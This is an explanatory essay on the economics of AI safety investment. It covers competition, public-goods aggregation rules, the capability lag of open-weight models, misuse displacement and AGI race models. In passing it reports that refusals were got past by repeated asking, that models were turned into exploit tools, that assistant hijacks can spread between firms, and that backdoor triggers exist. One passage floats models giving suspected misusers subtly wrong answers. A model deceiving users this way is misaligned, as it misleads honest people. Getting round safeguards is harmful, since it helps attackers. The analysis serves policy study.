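Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token. Charging per token raises the firm's cost on every sale and weakens the firm against its rivals, so the provider can earn less from the same saving.

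Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than is best for the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, sells more, and takes customers from its rivals. Suppose ten firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, three quarters of what a firm gains from a small cut in its accident costs comes out of its rivals' profits. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the data, each firm ends up with twice as much effective data as would be best for the industry.

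"Too much" here means too much for the shareholders. If the customers' gains from lower prices count as well, the excess in the ten-firm example shrinks to about 3%. In an appendix, Tsoy also counts the uncompensated harm that accidents do to customers. If more data would reduce this harm by the same proportion as the firms' own accident costs, the firms are investing too little once the harm exceeds about 8% of those costs. If the harm equals those costs, the firms have about 24% less effective data than they should. Losses to third parties would count in the same way, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this model that deployers already do more than enough.

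(There is one complication. A safer firm sells more, and more sales mean more of whatever accidents remain. If better data can't prevent most of the harm, the additional sales may do more damage than the safety work prevents.)

Adding competitors can make the product safer or less safe, depending on the size of the market. As firms enter a small market, each one earns less and has less reason to collect data, so safety can fall. Once the market is large enough for the provider to do all the safety work, another firm raises safety because the provider has one more customer that benefits. If the firms switch to an open-weight model and no provider adds safety data to it, they lose the provider's shared contribution, and total investment is generally lower.

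In the model, it also makes no difference who formally bears the accident costs. If the law moved part of these costs from the firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees by the same amount and everyone would invest as before.

### Why a floor backfires in only one of the models

Tsoy finds that a floor never leads the provider to do less, and that it changes nothing if it is below the level the firms would pay for themselves. Suppose again that there are 100 firms and the provider gets half of any saving, but that each firm would pay for only 20 effective points on its own. Without a floor, the provider collects about 460 points, giving each firm about 21.5, and the firms add nothing. If a regulator requires 30, the provider collects about 620 points, giving each firm 25, and each firm adds the last five.

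Tsoy attributes the difference to the stylised quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to the fact that it doesn't directly include competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix their revenue shares before doing any work, even when they bargain over the shares, so the developer's share stays the same however much work it leaves to the specialist. Tsoy's provider negotiates after doing its safety work. A firm that still has to collect a lot of data can't pay as much, so a provider that leaves the work to its customers gets a lower fee.

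Which paper better describes the real market probably depends on the customer. A hospital chain that compares finished models and then negotiates a contract resembles one of Tsoy's firms. A start-up that agrees on a revenue share for a product that doesn't exist yet more closely resembles Laufer and colleagues' specialist. Neither paper tests its predictions on actual contracts.

Tsoy limits his results to lower-impact errors, where it is reasonable to assume that accidents decline smoothly as safety data grows. He also assumes that the firms are alike and that access to the model doesn't let one of them drive the rest out of business. He includes refusing to help with misconduct among the safety properties, but it fits these assumptions least well because of attackers. Another thousand examples of scam requests may halve the number of scams that a chatbot assists by accident without blocking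 a trick that scammers have already found. A travel agency whose chatbot helped write a scam might also never hear about the victims, and then it would have no accident cost to reduce.

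## How the safety of many models adds up

Even if a travel agency and its model's provider both do careful safety work, a scammer can still use another company's model. Bystanders' safety therefore depends on the safeguards of every model the scammer could choose, and on how those safeguards combine.

Economists call the way separate contributions combine into the level of a public good an aggregation rule. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983) studied two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, as with a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the level of the largest, as when several people try for a single prize that would benefit them all.

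Suppose three equally capable models have safeguards of strength 9, 9 and 2, and someone can strengthen one model's safeguards by one unit.

| Rule | Level now | After a unit on a strong model | After a unit on the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Under the weakest-link rule, work on a strong model does not improve overall safety until the weak model has caught up, which takes seven units of work. After that, raising overall safety by one more unit takes three units of work, one for each model. Under the best-shot rule, the weak model's developer would have to add eight units before anyone was better off.

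### Who does the work under each rule

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out how much each party contributes if it considers only its own costs and benefits. Party i gets a value vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ. It chooses the effort that maximises

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the chance that the system holds.

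As an example with invented numbers, suppose that P(F) = F/(1 + F), so the system has a 67% chance of holding at level 2 and a 90% chance at level 9, and that each unit of effort costs $1 million. A developer on its own then stops at level √v − 1, where v is the value it places on safety, in millions of dollars. Two of the three developers value safety at $100 million, so each would stop at level 9. The third values it at $9 million and would stop at level 2.

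| Rule | What the three supply | What would be best for the three together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 in total | 13.5 in total |
| Weakest link | 2 each | 7.3 each |
| Best shot | 9, from one developer | 13.5, from one developer |

Under the sum rule, the third developer contributes nothing, because the two keen ones already supply more than it would pay for. Under best shot, one keen developer does everything and the other two free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the keen developers have nobody to free-ride on. They stop at 2 because anything more would be wasted. (Any equal level below 2 would also be stable, since nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party. Varian treats 2 as the likely outcome because all three prefer it.)

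Blomquist and colleagues attribute the undersupply of AI safety to free-riding. That explanation fits when overall safety is the sum of every model's safety, or when it depends only on the safest model (a "best shot"). If misusers always pick the least safe model, its developer undersupplies safety because it doesn't value safety very highly, not because it expects others to provide it.

Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under best shot. The example seems to contradict him, since the weakest-link developers fall furthest short of what would be best. The reason is that they differ so much. If all three valued safety at $100 million, each would go to 9 under the weakest-link rule, which is also the best level for the three together. Under the sum rule they would still supply 9 in total when 16.3 would be best.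 (Best shot does no worse than the sum in Varian's model, which leaves out differences in income.)

Even a level of 9 is best only for the developers. If people outside the three companies gain another $900 million from a system that doesn't fail, the best level for everyone combined is 19, but three identical developers still stop at 9.

Varian concludes that as more parties with different costs join, a system becomes more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because the sum depends on the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, while the weakest link depends on the party with the lowest. Under the weakest-link rule, each new company that releases models therefore adds to the risk that at least one of them cares little about safety.

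The order in which developers decide also matters, because later ones can see what earlier ones have done. Suppose the sum rule holds and there are two developers, one that values safety at $100 million and one that values it at $64 million. If they decide at the same time, the one that values safety more supplies 9 units. If it decides first, it supplies nothing and leaves the other to supply 7, because this saves it $9 million and lowers its chance of a working system only from 90% to 87.5%. Under the weakest-link rule, deciding in turn doesn't reduce safety in this way, because a developer that supplies less can't expect anyone to make up for it.

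Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute one after another under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

But weakest-link cooperation is fragile when nobody knows how much is enough. In Carlsson, Ek and Lange's *All It Takes Is One* (2021), students in groups of ten each received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. If a group missed a threshold, each member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold, and under the sum rule only the group's total mattered. Weakest-link groups were highly successful when they knew the threshold but almost always failed when they knew only a wide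 range in which it might lie. Under the sum rule, this uncertainty made no significant difference, because members who gave more could make up for those who gave less. Non-binding pledges improved groups' chances of reaching the threshold under both rules, particularly the weakest-link rule.

The participants were students and the stakes were small, so companies may behave differently. Still, developers are in the harder of the two positions on misuse, because nobody knows in advance how strong a safeguard must be to stop a skilled attacker.

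### Which rule fits which harm

The weakest-link rule fits misuse by someone who can choose any model. A scammer whom two chatbots refuse needs only a third that doesn't.

Accidents within one product work differently from misuse. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose, better safeguards on a rival's chatbot don't help her patient. Accidents add up across products, so the sum rule applies, with each model weighted by how much people use it. Suppose the two strong models have 50% and 45% of all use and the weak one has 5%. If the same effort would make each use safer by the same amount on any model, it does ten times as much good on the largest model as on the weak one. The weak model can therefore be the most urgent to fix for misuse and the least urgent for accidents.

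Safety research that everyone can copy is closest to a best-shot good, where the best single contribution sets the level for everyone. Once Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, a competitor had no reason to invent a worse method for the same purpose. AI Impacts' comparison with asteroid defense relies on the same rule. But the rule covers only the method itself. Each developer still has to apply the method, and for misuse, the developer that doesn't apply it sets the level of safety for everyone.

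Few cases fit one of Hirshleifer's rules perfectly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the rules as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker link" and "better shot" goods. Research is probably a better-shot good, because a second-best method can still contain an idea worth combining with the best one.

Preventing misuse is probably a weaker-link problem. Suppose 70% of misusers try every model and the rest stay with the one they already use, split evenly among the three. Misusers then face an average safeguard strength of 3.4. Adding one unit of strength to the weak model's safeguard raises that average by 0.8, while adding one unit to a strong model's raises it by 0.1. Improving the weak model still helps most, but safeguards on the strong models stop some people even while the weak one is available.

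### A weak safeguard matters only on a capable model

A poorly guarded model is no use to someone who wants to cause harm unless it is capable enough to help. For any particular harm, the weakest link is therefore the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to help cause it.

Suppose an attack needs a capability score of 70, and the three models are no longer equally capable. The well-guarded ones score 90 and 85. The weakly guarded one scores 60, which is too low for the attack, so the attacker has to get past a safeguard of strength 9. The leading models' safeguards delay him until the weakly guarded model's successor reaches 70, when he only has to get past a safeguard of strength 2.

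How much time depends largely on open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months.

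*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them than short tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

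Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later placed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. The December figures were 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

| Estimate | Date | Covers | Lag |
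|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public benchmarks show.

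An average lag can also hide that open-weight models are already capable enough for some harms. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. For this kind of attack, safeguards on the leading closed models no longer delay attackers.

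On other tasks the leading models are still ahead. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to vetted customers met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

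Open-weight models may still lack the abilities that the newest frontier models showed in the hardest published test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network with no planted route for an attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, one could do the same in March or April 2027. It might take longer, since AISI cautioned in July that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps at the frontier.

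### What the time is worth

A few months are valuable if defenders use them. Suppose a new hacking ability would cause $50 million of damage a month in unguarded hands, and defenders need ten months from its first appearance to close the holes it exploits. If the leading model had no safeguards, the damage would come to $500 million. If its safeguards hold and an unguarded model catches up after four months, six months of exposure remain and the damage is $300 million. With a lag of seven months it is $150 million. The same safeguards are therefore worth $200 million in one case and $350 million in the other, and the developer doesn't control the difference. (It has some influence on it, because a filter that stops rivals from copying a model's abilities may slow them down.)

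Some evidence suggests that defenders do use the time. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large American firms to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, to which Anthropic doesn't give access, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The smaller figure, still a substantial gain, seems more believable because it compares large firms with other large firms.

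Disclosing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, as the Firefox attacks show. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

### How much safeguards differ

A gap between 9 and 2 is plausible. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking, it found that their safeguards hindered it very little. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI and its American counterpart then jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations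 without refusing.

By contrast, attackers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer weapons filter and found one serious vulnerability. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the filter covers weapons and AISI was testing for hacking. But the gap between a few repeated requests and 198,000 attempts is too large for the difference in subject alone to explain.

So far, models with weak safeguards have fortunately also been less capable. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight hacking model when it came out, according to CAISI, the American institute, but it was still well behind the strongest closed models. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use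 it, in controlled environments. By October it was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's hacking index.

### When a blocked misuser goes elsewhere

A developer that blocks a scammer may have prevented a fraud or merely lost a customer. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement.

Suppose a chatbot blocks 1,000 scammers who would each have stolen $10,000 with its help. If 400 give up and 600 switch to a worse model and steal $7,000 each, the safeguard prevents $5.8 million of the $10 million in theft. If all 1,000 switch to a model that is just as good, the safeguard prevents nothing. The same safeguard therefore prevents less theft as open-weight models improve.

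Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's, and finds that the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If a unit of effort costs a developer $1 million and keeping a fraud ring out is worth $10 million to it, its ratio is 0.1. If a unit costs the ring $50,000 and success is worth $1 million, the ring's ratio is 0.05, so the ring keeps attacking even when the developer does all it can. If the developer also counted a $30 million benefit to bystanders, its ratio would fall to 0.025 and the ring would give up. If an unguarded model of equal quality were available, the ring would use that instead.

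Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) wrote the best-known study of how private precautions can shift crime onto others. They compared visible car security devices, such as steering-wheel locks, with Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. A thief who sees a steering-wheel lock can take the next car instead, so the lock may protect its owner at a neighbour's expense. Thieves can't see which cars have Lojack, so it makes every car riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available, while other crimes didn't change much. They estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional Lojack was 15 times its cost. Buyers got less than a tenth of that benefit, so too few people bought it.

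A refusal resembles the steering lock, because someone trying to misuse a model sees it at once and can try another. Account monitoring is more like Lojack. A scammer can't easily tell which companies watch for patterns across weeks of messages, so good monitoring at a few of them makes all hosted models riskier for scammers to use. This works only for hosted models, because someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer knows that no developer is watching.

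A developer could also hide its refusals, much as Lojack hides trackers in cars, by giving suspected misusers subtly wrong answers. They would then find it harder to know when to switch to another model. But unlike Lojack, which doesn't bother honest drivers, this could mislead honest users, because a researcher whom a filter flagged by mistake would get false information and trust it.

A steering lock can lead a thief to steal someone else's car, but a refusal sends a scammer to another tool to target the same victims. They are usually no worse off than if the first model had helped him, unless he moves to a tool where nobody can see what he is doing. OpenAI learned of the covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister because the user came back to ChatGPT to edit status reports.

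There is little direct evidence that misusers switch to another model when one blocks them. In the case where ChatGPT refused, the wider effort already had AI models on its own machines, so the refusal may not have caused any switch. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use such tools, but not that a closed model had turned them away. The clearest documented switch was by a defender, Hugging Face, which moved from commercial models to GLM-5.2.

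A skilled organisation with its own computers can easily switch to another model. Nobody knows how many ordinary scammers do. The known cases are a poor guide because people who give up after a refusal leave nothing to report.

### Firms that put their partners at risk

One model can endanger another model's users even when nobody is choosing between the two. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed a similar problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from a careless partner. An airline therefore gains less from screening when more of its partners are careless.

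The same can happen to companies whose AI assistants exchange messages. Suppose two firms would each lose $10 million from a hijacked assistant. An unprotected assistant has a 20% chance of being hijacked by a direct attack, and a 10% chance of passing a hijacking on to the partner's assistant, whether or not that assistant is protected against direct attacks. Protection costs each firm $1.9 million, and a firm can suffer the loss only once. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

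| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | $1.9 million | $2.9 million |
| Firm does without | $2.0 million | $2.8 million |

Each firm will buy protection if it expects the other to, and otherwise won't. It is therefore stable for both firms to buy protection or for neither to, although each is $0.9 million better off if both do. In general, with direct risk p, transferred risk q and loss L, a firm buys protection whatever its partner does if the cost is below p(1 − q)L, and never buys it if the cost is above pL. Here those limits are $1.8 million and $2 million. Kunreuther and Heal also show that in a larger group, a few firms that start buying protection can lead all the others to buy it too.

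Protection therefore has the opposite effect to a steering lock, since it lowers the danger to neighbours and gives them more reason to protect themselves. As under the weakest-link rule, firms can get stuck at a low level of protection that none of them wants.

### A group nearly as safe as its safest members

When one deployer controls several models, it can choose how to combine them. If it sends each request to a random model, the overall risk is the average of the models' risks, and one bad model can dominate that average. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method whose risk is close to that of the safest models, without anyone knowing which those are.

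Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and asks how probable each of the models finds it. It accepts the answer with a probability of

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If it rejects the answer, it draws another, and after R failed rounds it gives no answer at all.

If two of three models would give a certain harmful answer once in a million times and the third would give it once in a hundred, a random choice among them gives that answer about once in 300 times. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts it only about once in every 3,300 times it comes up. The algorithm always accepts a harmless answer that all three models are equally likely to give. Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's risk is never more than R times the average risk of the s safest models. In this example,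 with ten rounds (R = 10), the risk is at most one in 100,000.

The drawback is that the group sometimes gives no answer. The models have to assign a high enough probability to the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. For example, there are many good ways to write an email, and two models may produce quite different ones. The deployer also needs the probabilities each model assigns to an answer, which a closed model's developer may not provide.

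The method protects better against a hidden flaw in one model than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant a secret trigger in more than one of the three models, but a jailbreak that works on all three makes even the safest one riskier. The method also protects only those people affected by a product that uses it. A scammer who wants the least safe model's answer can go to that model directly.

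## How much safety developers supply of their own accord

Because a scammer can go straight to the least safe model, bystanders depend on how much safety each developer supplies voluntarily. Economists study such choices with the voluntary-contribution model, which Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analysed in a general form in *On the private provision of public goods*. Each party chooses how much to contribute to a public good, taking everyone else's contribution as given, and benefits from the total. Under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions where no party can do better by changing only its own.

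### Five developers and everyone else

Suppose there are five developers. Each unit of safety that any of them supplies is worth 1 to each developer and 15 to the rest of the world. Supplying s units costs a developer s²/2, so its marginal cost is s. Each developer supplies one unit, because at that point its marginal cost equals its own gain of 1. But each unit is worth 20 to the developers and the rest of the world combined, so by the Samuelson condition each developer should supply 20 units.

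| Units from each developer | Each developer's net gain | Rest of the world's gain | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each decides alone) | 4.5 | 75 | 97.5 |
| 5 (best for the five developers) | 12.5 | 375 | 437.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 20 (best for everyone) | −100 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The developers would all gain from an agreement to supply five units each. That is still only a quarter of the right amount, because they would not be counting the benefits to the rest of the world. If they each supplied 20 units, each would lose 100, so none would agree to that without being paid.

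Developers supply more safety if they receive some of the outside benefit. If customers pay extra for safety, or courts make developers pay for harm, a developer might receive 9 of the 15 that the outside world gains from each unit the developer itself supplies. Its own gain is then 10 a unit, and it supplies 10 units. That is half the right amount, but it achieves three quarters of the possible net gain because the first units are the cheapest.

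### When one developer's safety replaces another's

In this example a developer supplies one unit whatever the others do, because every unit is worth the same. In practice, a second filter usually catches fewer scams than the first, so suppose that one more unit is worth 2 − S/5 to each developer instead of always 1, where S is the total supply. The five still supply one unit each. But if a government institute adds four units, the total rises from 5 to 7 rather than 9, because each developer cuts its own supply to 0.6, an effect economists call crowding out.

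Moving money between contributors to a public good can leave their total contribution unchanged. Peter Warr first established this "neutrality" result in 1983, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review it in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Suppose two nonprofit labs have budgets of $120 million and $90 million, and each wants the two labs' combined safety spending to equal its own spending on other work. The first gives $50 million to safety and the second gives $20 million, which leaves each with $70 million for other work. If a funder moves $10 million from the first lab's budget to the second's, the labs give $40 million and $30 million instead, so total safety spending and each lab's other spending remain at $70 million.

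The result fails if the transfer makes someone stop contributing. With budgets of $150 million and $60 million, the first lab gives $75 million and the second gives nothing. (A profit-maximising developer is a different case. Extra cash with no conditions doesn't change what it earns from a unit of safety, so it has no reason to supply more.)

### What a developer gets back

Safety that also benefits its supplier is an impure public good. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, analysed purchases that produce a private and a public benefit together, such as a country's arsenal in a military alliance. They preferred the term "easy riding" for contributing too little, because "free riding" suggests contributing nothing. They also showed that crowding out can reverse, so that a party may contribute more when others do, if the private and public benefits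 are strong enough complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

One AI developer's safety could make another's more or less profitable. It could be more profitable if hospitals start asking for safety records once most developers publish them, and less profitable if safety is mainly a way to stand out from careless rivals. Suppose five developers each add safety until the cost of one more unit, which equals the number of units they supply, matches what they gain from it. In the first case, let that gain be 1 plus half the average supply of the other four. All five then supply 2 units, and if one commits to 6, the others rise to 2.8. In the second case, let the gain be 3 minus half the others' average. All five still supply 2 units, but if one commits to 6, the others drop to about 1.6.

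Customers are the most obvious source of private benefit from safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that buyers who prefer safer products and know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one. But buyers of AI systems can rarely judge how safe a system is, just as airline passengers can't inspect the aircraft's software.

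Even well-informed buyers pay mostly for safety that protects them. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as occupants. Drivers want working brakes for their own safety, and pedestrians benefit without paying. The buyer of a facial recognition system may have no such interest in preventing its misuse, and may even be misusing it. Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards against harmful uses of the technology.

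Some people pay to benefit others, for example by buying shade-grown coffee, which comes from plantations that shelter migratory birds. If 10 million subscribers to a $20-a-month chatbot each paid 2% more for a model that was harder to misuse, the developer would collect $48 million a year, more than enough for the $30 million upgrade to refusal training described earlier. But a subscriber who wants less fraud knows that one subscription hardly affects what the developer does, so buyers can free-ride on each other, much as developers do. They can also use the cheapest model and give the money they save to a safety charity.

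Concern for reputation motivates developers most when people can trace harm to their models. A fraud victim usually doesn't know which model wrote the messages, so even a famous developer, which has more to lose, may escape blame. Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is more complicated than economists often assume.

Liability can make developers pay for harms that customers ignore, but no court will collect damages after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can still deter unsafe deployment, because the same failure of a system to do what people intend can cause either a disaster that humanity survives or extinction. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of such a failure, and nine in ten failures would do $10 billion of damage that humanity survives. The developer's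 expected liability is $90 million. Spending money on safety to reduce that liability also reduces the risk of extinction, provided that the same safety work prevents both kinds of disaster.

### Developers would die too

Many technologies harm people who never bought them, and it isn't obvious that AI is unusual in this respect. An AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers, so it is unclear why rational, well-informed developers would race to build it. On this view, the main problem is ignorance, since nobody can predict well what widespread AI will do over decades. The remedy would be more research into the effects of AI rather than a tax on developers.

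Ignorance is certainly a problem. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly treated one of the lithium isotopes in its fuel as nearly inert.

But being exposed to a danger isn't the same as bearing its whole cost. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person to avoid. Imagine a developer worth $1 trillion with 5,000 employees. It can earn an extra $50 billion by taking a step that adds a 1% risk of killing everyone. The expected loss is $10 billion for the company and $500 million for its staff, so the step looks profitable. For 340 million Americans alone,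 the expected loss is $34 trillion. (If the company also counted the lives of a million shareholders, it would add $100 billion to the cost and refuse. Presumably few companies do that sum.)

The objection also assumes that a developer can avoid the danger by holding back. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of a 2026 model of the AI race, argues that firms might race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

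In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100 to a firm, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300. If one firm develops the technology alone, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If two firms race, it is 22%, and each has an even chance of winning.

| What the firm does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Develops alone | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 40 |
| Stays out while a rival develops alone | −0.15 × 300 = −45 |
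| Races against the rival | 0.78 × 50 − 0.22 × 300 = −27 |

Each firm prefers racing to staying out, even if it knows that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and leaves both firms worse off than if neither had raced.

The objection is weaker still for everyday misuse. An AI company's managers don't normally lose their savings when its chatbot helps a romance scammer.

### How the number of rivals changes the race

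*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

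Below a critical market size, firms in the model can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect to lose, as in the two-firm example above, where a single firm's payoff is 40 but each of two firms gets −27. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed.

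Polborn had reached a different conclusion on his own in 2025. In his model, having two competitors can be the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but if anyone goes beyond an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the player with the loosest restrictions affects that risk, so the others gain nothing by being stricter. In any equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels are possible.

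Polborn's condition for such an equilibrium implies that players loosen their restrictions at least until another 1% of loosening would cut the chance of survival by

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) percent

where N is the number of players, π is what winning is worth to the keenest player if a catastrophe costs 1, and α measures how far a technological lead decides who wins. A larger number means stronger pressure to be reckless. With α = 1, the formula gives these values:

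| Number of players | Winning is worth half the cost of catastrophe | Winning is worth ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Two rivals are the worst case in the first column but not in the second. Polborn limits the result to prizes that are fairly small compared with the catastrophe. That condition seems to hold if a developer cares about everyone who would die. If the developer counts only its own possible losses, the prize may be large by comparison, and adding a few rivals could make things worse, as in the later model.

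In both models, competition makes developers less safe than a single firm would be. In Polborn's model, a large enough advantage from looser restrictions can lead every developer to abandon restrictions, even if winning is worth very little compared with surviving. Firms in both models ignore losses to the rest of the world, so even a single developer could supply much less safety than it should.

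### When it pays to hold back together

Askell and colleagues give five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a company loses little by cooperating when the others don't, it gains little by not cooperating when the others do, and they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates. The five-developer example shows why trust may not be enough, because a developer does better by supplying 1 unit than 5 whatever it expects from the others. If all five supply 5 units, each gets 12.5, but one that secretly supplies only 1 gets 20.5. If the other four supply only 1 unit each, a developer gets −3.5 by supplying 5 and 4.5 by supplying 1.

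Suppose a developer caught breaking the agreement loses contracts worth 10, as long as the other four have kept to it. Keeping the agreement is then better by 2 if the others keep it, but worse by 8 if they don't. A developer should therefore keep it only if it is more than 80% sure that the others will. If the loss of 8 were reduced to 2, it would only need to be more than 50% sure.

How much developers invest in safety also depends heavily on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues accept that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that happens in AI, developers have less reason to rush.

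In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed of development at each moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm passes this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can either race at top speed or pace themselves, which means developing no faster than the threshold rises.

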